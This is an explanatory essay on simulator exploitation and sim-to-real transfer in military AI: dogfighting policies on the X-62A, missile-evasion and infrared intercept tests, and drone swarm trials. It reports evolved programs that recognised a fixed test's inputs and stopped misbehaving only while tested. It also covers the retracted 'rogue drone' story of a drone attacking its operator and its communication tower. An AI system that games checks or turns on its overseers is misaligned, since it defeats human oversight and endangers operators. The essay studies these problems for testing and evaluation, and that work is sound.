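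Fixing one error may only expose another. When William Punch and a group of physicists used a program to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, it put all the atoms in the same place, because the physicists' energy model allowed it. They patched the model, the program found another impossible arrangement, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration.

Lehman and colleagues chose their cases from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the cases show that exploitation happens in many kinds of simulator but not how often. Lehman and colleagues also distinguish simulator bugs from badly chosen goals. When Sims rewarded creatures for average speed over the ground, some evolved into tall towers that fell over. Kadian and colleagues list this as an exploit of a simulator flaw, but Lehman and colleagues attribute it to the goal, which seems right because a real tower would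 fall over too. Better physics would not have fixed the problem, so Sims had to change how he scored the creatures.

### Air combat planning and the "rogue drone"

Combat simulators leave much room for such exploits because they simplify so much. In the RAND study *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) connected learning software to AFSIM, a standard combat simulator of the US Department of Defense, and trained it on highly simplified missions against surface-to-air missiles. The simulated strike aircraft learned to coordinate with jammers and decoys, a sensible tactic. They also warn that the choice of reward can change behaviour drastically and unexpectedly, and that developers have to trade a simulator's speed against its accuracy.

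It is hard to check what such software learns. Zhang and colleagues report that few real missions have flown against air defences and that virtually all of them succeeded, so the records contain little about what gets an aircraft shot down. Suppose a simulated missile reaches exactly 40 km. A learned planner may route aircraft past at 40.1 km, since a wider detour takes longer and is no safer in the simulator. If the real range varies around 40 km with a standard deviation of 2 km, those aircraft will be within range nearly half the time. The same error would hardly affect a human planner who kept aircraft 50 km away.

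The best-known story about a military simulation of this kind describes a simulation that was never run. At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that was rewarded for destroying missile sites. According to PolitiFact's *US Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, he said that the drone attacked its operator when the operator refused permission to strike, and that after it was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower instead.

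An Air Force spokesperson said on 2 June that the service had not conducted any such simulation and called the story "a hypothetical thought experiment", according to Navy Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the thought experiment came from outside the military, as Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports. His talk was the source of the claim and he withdrew it, so the story is no evidence of how any real system behaves. The thought experiment also involves a badly chosen reward rather than a simulator error, because destroying a real tower would cut a real link.

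### Four checks and their blind spots

The most obvious check is to run the finished policy, without retraining, in a second simulator. This works to the extent that the two simulators have different errors. If their errors were unrelated, the policy that appeared to succeed 72% of the time would fall back to a success rate of about 60%. If both simulators used the same terrain data and missile ranges, and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would still succeed about 70% of the time.

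A lower score in the second simulator doesn't prove exploitation either. AIhub's *Maintaining the illusion of reality* (2020) describes experiments in which learned policies did poorly when researchers disabled one of a simulated robot's joints or added obstacles. A sound policy can also fail because the second simulator differs from the first in ways unrelated to any error.

Engineers can also look for implausible states by logging forces, speeds, energy and contact with solid objects, and flagging any run that exceeds what the hardware could survive. Such a log would have caught Feldt's braking software at once if it had recorded the drum pressure as well as the faulty force. For less physical problems, engineers can track events. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, did this for two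 learned programs that defend a simulated computer network, and could see in detail where each succeeded or failed. But a log can't flag a state that looks normal. For example, an aircraft could plausibly be 40.1 km from a missile launcher, and the mistake lies in what the simulator does next.

Adding noise catches that kind of mistake. If testers randomly vary the missile's range by a couple of kilometres, the learned route's survival rate drops from 100% to about half. Noise is much less useful against an exploit that needs no precision, such as sliding along a wall, which works at almost any angle. Random noise may also miss the few moments when a policy is most sensitive. In *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2025) instead time their disturbances and target particular observations. A failure under such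 an attack reveals a weakness in the policy, though not necessarily an error in the simulator.

Finally, experts can watch the runs. Lehman and colleagues describe a program that inferred underground rock layers from echoes. It scored very well on a standard geological measure, but an expert who saw the layouts dismissed them as absurd. But experts can't watch millions of runs or see a rounding error, and they may reject a tactic only because nobody has used it before.

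All four checks become less useful if developers retrain until the policy passes. Charles Ofria, who studied self-copying computer programs, tried to remove every variant that copied itself faster than its parent by measuring its speed in a separate test. The test always used the same inputs, and programs soon evolved that stopped copying whenever they received those inputs. When he randomized the inputs, programs evolved that used their faster method only some of the time, so some still passed. Testers should therefore keep at least one simulator hidden from developers.

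### Telling an artefact from a new tactic

How strange a tactic looks is a poor guide to whether it would work outside the simulator. The ring attack on the Go program KataGo looks like bad play, but it wins under the actual rules of Go. Testers who rejected every tactic that surprised an expert would lose much of the benefit of training. In simulated dogfights, learned pilots had perfect information about the opponent and favoured head-on gun attacks. Whether such attacks are useful depends on what a real aircraft can sense.

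A better approach is to change one part of the simulator at a time to find out which part produces the advantage. Suppose a drone learns to follow trucks from low down, inside their dust trails, and succeeds 90% of the time. The dust may be hiding the drone from the driver, or the simulator may be leaving the dust out of the drone's camera image. If success falls to 50% when engineers add dust to the image, the policy was relying on a clear view it won't have in the field. If success falls only when they let the simulated driver see through dust, the policy was relying on concealment, which would also work in the field.

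They can then measure that part in reality, which is usually much cheaper than a full trial. Driving behind a truck on a dry track would show how much the camera can see, and pushing the indoor robot against a wall would have quickly exposed the sliding. They can't measure an enemy's missile launcher this way, so a tactic that depends on its exact range needs a safety margin that covers the uncertainty, even though the margin will lower the tactic's score in the simulator.

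## From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

The learned pilots that favoured head-on gun attacks came from the AlphaDogfight Trials, a series of simulated dogfights that DARPA ran in 2019 and 2020. They were a low-risk first step towards the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, in which DARPA planned to put similar software into real aircraft. By December 2022, ACE policies were flying a modified F-16, and their developers could start to see how much of the simulated performance carried over to the real aircraft.

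### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator, according to *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022). The simulator used JSBSim, an open-source flight model, to calculate how two F-16s moved and rotated. Eight teams wrote policies to fly them. Pope, Ide and colleagues, who built Lockheed Martin's entry, explain in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2023) that the simulator supplied the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft without sensor noise. A policy could adjust its aircraft's ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second.

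APL also trained practice opponents by self-play. Each new policy fought frozen copies of its predecessors, facing the stronger ones more often. Once the new policy won often enough, it joined the pool and training continued with a new version. Heron Systems, a small American company, used a more varied league of 102 policies that differed in their goals, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. Its entry, Falco, trained for about five weeks on billions of dogfights, according to *DARPA*, Aviation Week's report on the final.

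The simulated F-16s had no guns. An aircraft damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a cone that extended 1 degree to each side of the nose, at a distance d of 500 to 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

D = (3000 − d) / 2500

An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it flew below 1,000 feet. If both survived for five minutes, the fight was a draw.

In August 2020 Falco beat Lockheed Martin's policy 16–4 in the final. It then beat a human pilot 5–0, mainly with accurate forward gun attacks as the aircraft first met. The pilot had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course and had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. Lockheed Martin's policy also beat a graduate of that course 5–0, with head-on and side shots. Two policies with different designs won in a similar way, which suggests the simulated fight favoured the tactic.

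### Why head-on attacks worked so well

The damage rule rewarded pilots for flying very close. Suppose two aircraft approach each other at 1,760 feet a second (1,200 miles an hour) and one holds the other in its cone from 3,000 feet down to 500. The pass takes 1.4 seconds. By the time the distance has shrunk to d, the attacker has done this share of the damage:

((3000 − d) / 2500)²

The share of damage done is 16% by 2,000 feet and 77% by 800 feet, so the last 0.17 seconds account for the remaining 23%. Pope and colleagues report that in the final their policy scored 7% more shots than Falco, but from further away. Inside 800 feet it tended to break off and position itself for the next pass, while Falco kept pointing at its opponent.

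Holding an aircraft in such a narrow cone requires very good information. At 1,000 feet, 1 degree spans only 17 feet. If an opponent is crossing at 300 feet a second and its reported position is a tenth of a second old, a policy that doesn't correct for the delay aims 30 feet behind it and misses the cone. Perfect state information removed this problem.

The cone also acted instantly. If a real gun fires shells at 3,400 feet a second from an aircraft 3,000 feet from its target and closing at 1,760 feet a second, the shells take 0.58 seconds to arrive, ignoring air resistance. A target that starts a 5 g turn as the gun fires moves 27 feet sideways in that time, which could make the shells miss. With the cone, Heron also didn't have to teach Falco when to pull the trigger, a skill for which its lead developer said training data were "really sparse".

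Safety rules explain part of the human pilot's difficulty. In training, American pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take gunshots at angles above 135 degrees, which rules out head-on shots. The simulator didn't enforce these limits, and DARPA's programme manager told Aviation Week that both aircraft routinely broke them. The pilot pointed out that the rules build habits, and that Falco could exploit his reluctance to fly into another aircraft's path. These habits could also be a weakness in war, where the rules wouldn't apply. But the 5–0 score doesn't show how a pilot trained to accept close, head-on passes would have done.

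Some of the simplifications helped the human. He felt no g-forces, his headset showed him where to look for his opponent, and he could change tactics between fights, while the policies could not learn during the event. In the fifth fight he descended towards the minimum altitude, a sensible tactic because Heron's earlier policies had flown too low in almost half of their defensive situations. He survived longer but still lost.

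The result of a single fight could also depend on tiny numerical differences. Lockheed Martin's team found that the same network's outputs differed by around one part in a million between graphics processors, which was sometimes enough to change who won. If a position error of a millionth of a foot doubled every second, it would reach a foot after 20 seconds and about 1,000 feet after 30. The team made its policies more consistent by cutting off the extra decimal places. A real F-16 differs from its flight model by far more than a rounding error, so testers shouldn't expect a live dogfight to repeat a simulated one move for move. It is more useful to compare success rates over many fights.

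### First flights on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for research. Engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft, partly through what Lockheed Martin (2023) calls a Model Following Algorithm. This makes it convenient for testing, but possibly easier for a policy to fly than an ordinary fighter. If its software makes it respond like the simulated F-16, there are fewer differences between simulation and flight.

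ACE had planned to fly small drones before full-size aircraft. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the program skipped that stage and saved a year or more. In December 2022, EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL each flew policies on the X-62A against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. Software flew the aircraft for over 17 hours that month.

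In September 2023 the X-62A spent two weeks fighting a crewed F-16. It began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finally flew nose-to-nose passes. Defense News reports that the aircraft had made 21 test flights since December 2022. Two pilots sat in the cockpit to monitor the system and switch between policies, but they never had to take over. This is good evidence that the tests were safe. Even if none of the 21 flights needed a takeover, the true takeover rate could still be as high as about 13% per flight, at 95% confidence.

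The win-loss record from the live dogfights remains secret, so it can't be publicly compared with the simulated 5–0 result. Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, cited "national security reasons" when reporters asked who had won, according to the defence news site TWZ.

The flights also tested a milder form of the head-on attack. In the nose-to-nose passes, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Under the AlphaDogfight rule, an attacker that broke off at that distance would have done only 16% of the damage available in a full pass. Even at the 1,000-foot separation limit that Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes, it would have done 64%. The live fights therefore don't show whether Falco's winning tactic would work in a real aircraft.

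### What differed in flight

Officials have openly acknowledged the gap but have published few details. After the first flights, DARPA reported no major issues and "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Valpiani later spoke of many differences, but neither he nor DARPA published a list or measurements of them.

Shield AI reports that during early flights, test pilots noticed the software closing in too aggressively for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers added this rule to the training, and the company says precision and safety improved in the next tests.

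The company doesn't give the rule's numbers, but an example shows why one would help. Suppose a fighter approaching from behind must stay 1,000 feet away and can reduce its closing speed by at most 10 feet per second every second. It can safely close at up to 200 feet per second when it is 3,000 feet away, but at only 100 when it is 1,500 feet away. If it is still closing at 200 feet per second at 1,500 feet, it will come within 1,000 feet even if it starts slowing down immediately.

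Shield AI presents the episode as a difference between simulation and flight, but its account doesn't show whether the simulated aircraft slowed down too easily or the training reward gave too little weight to a steady approach. Engineers would fix the first problem by measuring the real aircraft's drag and engine response, and the second by changing the reward. The closing-speed rule could hide an error in the flight model without correcting it for other manoeuvres.

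To judge whether a policy was ready for live flight, Shield AI also expected it to win more than 90% of the fights it started with an advantage and to be shot down in fewer than 10% of those it started on the defensive. Shield AI hasn't published live scores from the same starting positions for comparison.

Another important simplification was giving the X-62A its opponent's position. The X-62A had no sensors that could follow an aircraft in every direction, so engineers fitted pods to both aircraft and sent the crewed F-16's state information over a data link. Valpiani called these data "perfect", but Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who ran ACE, told the same group of reporters that they contained noise and were less clean than simulated data. That noise was a real difference from AlphaDogfight. But even a noisy link always identifies the right aircraft, and an enemy wouldn't transmit his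 position.

### Have Remy

Have Remy, a 2025 project of the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin, studied the move from simulation to flight more directly. It trained policies to dodge missiles in simplified simulators whose settings varied at random, a technique called domain randomization. Flight test engineer James Wang told Aerospace America that the hope was for real flight to fall within the range of conditions covered in training.

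Lockheed Martin produced dozens of policies. The best advanced from a low-fidelity simulator to a medium-fidelity and then a high-fidelity one, where students sat in the cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to see in flight. At least five policies went on to about six live flights in autumn 2025. Before each run, the crew chose a policy and a scenario on a tablet. The software then flew the X-62A until the aircraft evaded a simulated missile, was hit by it, or exceeded a safety limit.

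Most of the manoeuvres were familiar to the pilots, but some were not. In one case, the software turned left by banking right and pushing the nose towards the aircraft's belly, which lifted the crew out of their seats. Few pilots would choose to do this, since people tolerate negative g badly, but that isn't a concern in an uncrewed aircraft. The flight showed that a real F-16 can perform the manoeuvre, but couldn't show whether the manoeuvre would defeat a real missile.

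The live flights, like the training, used a simulated missile. If real missiles turn more tightly, an aircraft flown by the software could escape the simulated one every time and still be hit in combat. Have Remy therefore tested whether the aircraft would fly as expected, but it was a much weaker test of whether the tactics would work.

The participants all judged the transfer successful. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) goes further, claiming "robust sim-to-real transfer" over more than 100 test points. It also says engineers could recreate the real behaviour in simulation, and that the project tried out software for monitoring how closely the policies' performance in flight matched their performance in simulation. This suggests that somebody compared the two numerically, but these accounts don't include any such comparisons.

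Success rates would be hard to compare precisely with so few flights. If five policies had 20 test points each and one policy evaded the missile 14 times, the 95% confidence interval for its real success rate would run from about 46% to 88%. Simulated rates of 50% and 85% would both fit that result. Flight paths would be more informative, because testers could compare the aircraft's position, speed and g-loading with the simulation throughout each run. They would also be useful in scenarios where no aircraft could have escaped, and Have Remy included some of these.

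### How much vehicle dynamics can matter

An experiment in *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) shows what can happen when software designed for one aircraft flies another. Sun and Tan built a simulator for combat beyond visual range, also based on JSBSim, and divided the flying into two layers. Every 0.4 seconds, a learned policy chooses changes in heading, altitude and speed, and decides whether to fire. A conventional controller then moves the control surfaces and throttle to make those changes.

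They trained a policy only on a simulated F-16, then froze it and had it fly five types of aircraft against the same scripted opponent, for 960 fights each. In one set of fights the controller had settings made for the aircraft it was flying. In the other, every aircraft used the F-16's settings. The policy's win rates were:

| Simulated aircraft | Aircraft's own controller settings | F-16 controller settings |
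|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8% | 53.1% |
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% |

The F-16 row serves as a check because its settings were the same in both sets, and its two scores differ by no more than chance would explain. For the F-22, the policy, aircraft and opponent also stayed the same, so the wrong controller settings must have caused the fall from 80% to zero. A tester who saw only the zero might have blamed the tactics and retrained the policy.

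Training on more aircraft didn't solve the problem. Sun and Tan trained a second policy on all five aircraft, and in the F-22 it won 77% of its fights with the right controller settings but 0.3% with the wrong ones. A policy that only chooses headings and speeds evidently can't compensate for a controller that fails to achieve them.

Sun and Tan recovered only aggregate results from an archive, without records of individual fights, so no one can check whether the F-22 crashed, flew badly or ran out of time. The experiment also took place entirely in simulation, and an F-22 differs from an F-16 far more than a real F-16 should differ from a good model of one. The 80-point drop shows how badly a mismatch in vehicle dynamics can hurt performance, but it doesn't predict how much performance would fall in a real F-16.

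Engineers may be able to make transfer easier by tuning the controller on the real aircraft until it produces the turns and speeds the policy commands, leaving the policy itself unchanged. They would still have to check the policy at the edge of the aircraft's performance, where no controller can produce everything the policy commands.

### HAVE HEAT and the use of a real sensor

In April 2026 the X-62A finally tracked a live target with a sensor of its own. The HAVE HEAT project used Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that finds aircraft by their heat. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the software used live infrared data to direct the aircraft to intercept an airborne target. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports a total of 27 intercepts over eight flights, with a T-38 jet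 trainer as the target.

This is a clear advance on the 2023 dogfights. The aircraft in those earlier tests exchanged data the entire time, according to TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*. In HAVE HEAT, unlike with a data link, errors in the pod's measurements could affect where the X-62A flew and therefore what the pod detected next.

Lockheed Martin doesn't say how many attempts failed, so the number of intercepts isn't enough to calculate a success rate. If none failed, the true rate is probably above 89%, but if the software needed 40 attempts, it succeeded in only about two thirds of them.

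The T-38's flight path matters too, and Lockheed Martin doesn't describe it. An infrared sensor measures a target's direction but can't directly measure its distance. D'Urso (2026), in *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Legion IRST Networking with Pod-to-Pod Data Link*, reports that two F-16s with linked pods can triangulate the distance almost instantly. If the F-16s are 5 km apart, they see a target 50 km away in directions that differ by almost 6 degrees.

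With one pod and no outside help, software has to estimate distance from how the direction to the target changes over time. Suppose the target is 50 km away and the aircraft flies 5 km across the line of sight, which takes 20 seconds at 250 metres a second. If the target meanwhile moves 1 km further sideways than the software assumed, the estimated distance will be about 42 or 63 km, depending on which way the target moved. A target that holds a steady course is therefore much easier to intercept than one that keeps turning. The 27 intercepts would be far more impressive if the T-38 manoeuvred hard.

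An intercept is also easier to arrange with a single sensor than a dogfight is. In a close fight, the opponent often passes beside or behind the aircraft, out of the sensor's view, and the software has to find the opponent again. The next upgrade will add a radar to the X-62A, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* says researchers will then be able to study how software combines data from the two sensors. The Air Force has also started flight tests of six other modified F-16s, which Hefron said would be able to sense their surroundings in ways the X-62A could not.

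### What has transferred so far

The tests replaced different parts of the simulation with real ones:

| Test | Aircraft | Opponent | Source of the opponent's position | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Simulated F-16 | Human pilot in a simulator | Exact simulator data | Damage cone |
| First X-62A flights, 2022 | Real | Simulated aircraft | Simulation | Simulated |
| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | Real | Crewed F-16 | Data link, with noise | Mock attacks |
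| Have Remy, 2025 | Real | Simulated missile | Simulation | Simulated |
| HAVE HEAT, 2026 | Real | Live T-38 | Infrared pod | None reported |

The evidence that simulation training transfers to real aircraft is strongest for manoeuvring. In four campaigns, policies trained mostly in simulation by several developers have flown a real fighter through demanding manoeuvres. Without published flight data, outsiders can't tell how accurately the simulators predicted those manoeuvres, but the simulators were good enough to produce policies that could fly the aircraft.

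The evidence for sensing is much weaker, because only HAVE HEAT used the aircraft's own sensor to follow a target. No reports of these tests describe an opponent trying to defeat that sensor, for example by dropping flares or hiding in cloud. The crewed F-16 fought back in 2023, but it was broadcasting its position.

Real weapons remain the least tested part. A live missile can fail to launch, shells can miss, and damage may not stop the target, but simulated weapons can leave all of this out. Testers could examine some of these problems without endangering a pilot by having the software fire at an uncrewed target aircraft. This would show whether the shots the policy learned to take with a perfect cone or a simulated missile would hit with a real weapon.

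## Drone swarms in simulation and in the field

The F-16 trials tested one autonomous aircraft at a time. In a swarm, each vehicle also has to respond to the others, so one vehicle's error can disturb its neighbours. Faults that are rare in a single drone will also occur somewhere in the swarm on most missions.

If each of 100 drones launches successfully 95% of the time, and failures are independent, the chance that all of them launch is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. If the drones are interchangeable, adding ten spares raises the chance that at least 100 launch to about 98%. But if a task needs five drones with particular cameras, all five launch only 77% of the time. Spares also don't help when one cause stops many vehicles at once, as in 2025, when more than a dozen of the US Navy's drone boats idled together. A simulator that starts with every drone already in the air omits these failures.

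### How errors spread

If two drones locate themselves by satellite, each with a typical error of 3 metres, their estimates of the distance between them will typically be off by 4.2 metres (3√2). Late and missing position reports increase this error, because a drone flying at 8 metres a second gets 8 metres further from its last reported position with each second that passes.

A drone that swerves because of such an error forces its neighbours to react. If each drone swings 10% further than the one before it, a 1-metre swerve grows to 6.7 metres after 20 more drones but only 1.2 metres after two, so a trial with three drones would barely reveal the problem.

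### One flocking rule, step by step

Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018), in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, describe a rule that keeps a flock together without a central controller. Each drone calculates the velocity it wants 20 times a second:

1. It starts with its current direction and the flock's chosen speed.
2. For every drone closer than a distance r₀, it adds a push directly away from that drone, equal to p(r₀ − r), where r is the distance between them and p sets the strength.
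3. If its velocity differs too much from a neighbour's, it adds a correction that reduces the difference.
4. It treats each nearby wall or obstacle as an imaginary drone flying away from that wall or obstacle, and moves towards that drone's velocity.
5. It adds everything up and limits the result to a maximum speed.

The difference allowed in step 3 depends on how much room the drones have to brake. Beyond a short distance, it is

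√(2ad − a²/q²)

where d is the distance left before the stopping point, a is the deceleration and q controls the final slowdown. With a at 2 metres per second squared and q at 1 per second, the drones may differ by 6 metres a second when d is 10 metres, but by only 2 when d is 2 metres.

Step 2 alone can show how delay causes oscillation. Suppose a drone hovers between two stationary neighbours 30 metres apart, with r₀ at 30 metres and p at 0.25 per second. If the drone is x metres to the right of the midpoint, the right-hand neighbour pushes it left at 0.25(15 + x) metres a second and the left-hand one pushes it right at 0.25(15 − x), so it moves towards the midpoint at 0.5x metres a second. If the drone updates its speed once a second, it halves its offset every second.

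Now suppose the drone acts on an old value of x, because measuring, sending data and changing speed all take time. It starts 8 metres to the right, and negative numbers mean it is to the left:

| Delay | Start | After 2 s | After 5 s | After 12 s | After 19 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 m | 2 m | 0.3 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 1 second | 8 m | 0 m | −1 m | −0.1 m | 0 m |
| 3 seconds | 8 m | 0 m | −10 m | 12 m | −14.3 m |

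With a one-second delay, the drone overshoots a little and settles. With a three-second delay, it keeps moving left long after passing the midpoint, and each swing is larger than the last. After 19 seconds, it is less than a metre from a neighbour. Reducing p to 0.2 would make the swings die out, but the drone would also react more weakly to a real risk of collision.

Engineers using a simulator without delay would have reason to make the opposite change, because setting p to 0.5 returns the simulated drone to the midpoint in one second, which looks ideal. The same setting makes the drone swing 8 metres to either side indefinitely when there is a one-second delay.

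### Thirty drones in flight

Vásárhelyi and colleagues had flown ten drones with an earlier flocking rule, but the drones' paths oscillated and the rule did not work above 4 metres a second. For the new rule, they built a simulator with a one-second communication delay, a limited radio range, slow responses to commands, position errors and wind. They generally chose to overestimate the errors.

An evolutionary search then tuned the rule's 11 parameters. For each flock speed, it ran 15,000 simulated ten-minute flights with 100 drones. A score from 0 to 1 measured how well the flock avoided collisions, stayed together and flew in the same direction at the right speed.

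| Flock speed | Best simulated score | Average of 100 further simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 6 m/s | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 8 m/s | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Some of the drop comes from selecting the best of so many runs. The further simulations also included occasional collisions, defined as two drones coming within 3 metres of each other. The settings found by the search kept the flock tighter but carried a small risk of collision, so the team strengthened the repulsion and alignment by hand before flying.

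Thirty quadcopters then flew at the same height inside a virtual square 200 to 260 metres wide, at 4, 6 and 8 metres a second. In stable flights of 10 to 15 minutes, they never hit each other or the virtual walls and obstacles. The average distance to the nearest neighbour varied between 12 and 30 metres, and the smallest distance between any two drones stayed between about 5 and 15 metres.

In the simulator, every radio message within range arrived after the same delay. In a typical real flight, drones received only 40% to 80% of the messages from nearby drones, and long outages became more common beyond about 50 metres. But each drone sent about 11 messages a second, and the others filled gaps by projecting its last known position forward, so the simulator was probably harsher than reality in the way that mattered most for collisions.

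The experiment is good evidence that a simulator with pessimistic assumptions can produce a rule that works outdoors, but much weaker evidence that the simulator can predict a flight. This is because the simulated flocks had 100 drones and different parameters, and the published flights were chosen to show typical patterns. Simulating 30 drones with the parameters used in the flights would have allowed a closer comparison.

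*Simulate Less, Expect More* (2023) makes simulated robots less capable than the real ones in every way possible, so real robots should be able to carry out any behaviour that works in simulation. However, this can rule out useful behaviours that the real robots could have managed.

### OFFSET's final experiment

DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme aimed to put up to 250 small air and ground vehicles into mock city battles. Two teams took part in the final experiment, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. CCAST, a team that included Raytheon BBN, planned for at least 250 vehicles but had only 183, of which 139 could fly. Northrop Grumman's team brought 274 and eventually used 174 at once.

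Both teams could add virtual vehicles to the real ones and command them together. This gave the operator a larger swarm without further crowding the launch area or the sky. Brown and Adams (2023) report in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* that CCAST's virtual drones neither blocked real drones nor were blocked themselves. A combined total of real and virtual vehicles is therefore weak evidence that the same number of real vehicles could operate together.

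Before the experiment, CCAST ran 800 simulations of a launch at Fort Campbell. In these simulations, the number of blockages (times when a drone could not find a clear path) was a misleading measure of congestion. Parking the drones 2 metres apart produced the fewest blockages but was the worst spacing, because the blockages lasted longer and many drones stayed stuck near the launch area.

The simulated launch area was a block of about 37 by 41 metres, mostly a car park. The real one covered nearly the same total area but consisted of three strips, the longest a road 6 metres wide with power lines beside it. The team could still draw general lessons about spacing from the simulations, but it had not simulated the layout it had to use.

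On 16 November, CCAST placed 91 vehicles in the launch area and deployed 74. This doesn't mean that 17 failed to launch, since Brown and Adams don't explain why those vehicles stayed behind. They later ran the shift's mission plan 20 times in simulation and compared the first hour:

| Drone blockages | Real shift | Simulated average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| New ones at the start | 31 | 38 (9.4) |
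| Lasting up to 30 seconds | 195 | 203 (23.6) |
| Lasting 30 seconds to a minute | 46 | 17 (3.2) |

The simulator predicted the initial congestion and the number of short blockages well, but the real shift had nearly three times as many blockages of 30 seconds to a minute as it predicted. Brown and Adams call the durations very similar and report a correlation of 0.996 between the real and simulated results. That figure is high largely because most blockages were short in both. It would also be the same if the simulator had predicted twice as many blockages of every length, because correlation does not depend on scale.

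Two omissions from the simulation may also have partly cancelled each other out. The simulation had no enemies, so virtual drones crowded around a fortified building where, in the field, simulated weapons had disabled real drones and sent them home. It also left out orders the swarm's commander gave during the real shift, some to free stuck drones and others to send more drones out. The agreement between the simulation and the field results might not hold with fewer enemies or a less active commander.

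### Failures of radio, maps and positioning

Northrop Grumman's team found some of its worst problems in earlier field experiments, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). The team first used ordinary Wi-Fi, but concrete buildings created large areas with no signal. It then switched to a mesh network, in which vehicles relay each other's messages. With more than a few tens of vehicles on this network, too many radios transmitted at once, causing heavy data loss and repeated transmissions. The standard messaging software could not handle this, so the team had to write its own.

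Small trials can miss failures caused by radio congestion. If every vehicle has to send a separate message to every other vehicle, 10 vehicles send 90 messages and 100 send 9,900. A simulation that gives each pair of vehicles its own link will also miss these failures, because real radios share a limited number of channels.

At Fort Campbell, the virtual map was missing some trees, so the operator had to mark them by hand as areas to avoid. Sensing and positioning errors also kept ground vehicles from entering buildings on their own, which mostly limited the team to the reconnaissance phase of the mission. When a vehicle failed at a task, another had to take over or the commander had to change the plan, so one positioning error could disrupt the work of several vehicles.

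*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* presents the 174 vehicles as proof that one operator can control more than 150. One operator did give the commands, but worked with a commander, a health engineer and a field operations officer, and another eight or nine people helped deploy and maintain the vehicles. A simulation that counts only the operator would badly underestimate how many people the swarm needs.

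### When the best simulated design loses

Simulation errors can cause rank reversal, a change in which swarm design looks best. Suppose ten drones search an area using a shared plan. They find every target if all ten receive the plan, but only half if any drone misses it. A simpler design, in which the drones patrol without communicating, always finds 80%.

| Chance that each drone receives the plan | Shared plan | Simple patrol |
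|---|---|---|
| 99.5%, in the original simulator | 98% | 80% |
| 93%, in an altered simulator | 74% | 80% |
| 90%, in the field | 67% | 80% |

The reversal appears in the altered simulator even though its message loss is still too low. Testers can therefore find a fragile design with an imperfect second simulator, but only if they alter something the design depends on. If they had changed only the wind, the shared plan would still have ranked first.

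Mauro Birattari's group at the Université libre de Bruxelles studies software that automatically designs swarm behaviour in simulation. In *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (2023), the group judges how well design methods handle the sim-to-real gap by how much performance drops on real robots. The group also argues that moving control software to a different type of robot creates similar difficulties. Trying a design on several simulated robot types could therefore give testers another way to spot fragile designs.

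*Show me what you want* (2023) compared three design methods on four missions. EvoStick evolves a neural network, Chocolate assembles ready-made behaviours, and Demo-Cho does the same as Chocolate but learns its goal from demonstrations. All three performed similarly in simulation and worse on real robots. On the real robots, they remained about equal in three missions, but Chocolate and Demo-Cho beat EvoStick in the fourth. This shows that methods with similar scores in simulation can perform differently on real robots, though it isn't a full reversal because EvoStick was not ahead in simulation. One explanation is that ready-made behaviours leave a design method less freedom to exploit errors in the simulator.

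### Military trials in 2025 and 2026

Most recent military trials have been demonstrations, which show that a swarm can do something but not how accurately a simulator predicted it. In a live-fire event in Florida, one operator directed three Auterion attack drones, which destroyed three separate targets, according to Kiến Thức's *Auterion thử nghiệm bầy đàn drone Skynode tấn công đa mục tiêu*. Even if these were the only three attempts, three hits would rule out only success rates below about 37%, with 95% confidence.

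Lockheed Martin demonstrated a defensive swarm that forms a barrier against attacking drones. According to Mediafax's *Noul război*, the company says the formation held when some drones temporarily lost their connection. This is more useful than a demonstration with perfect links, but its value depends on how many drones lost contact, for how long, and whether they were next to each other.

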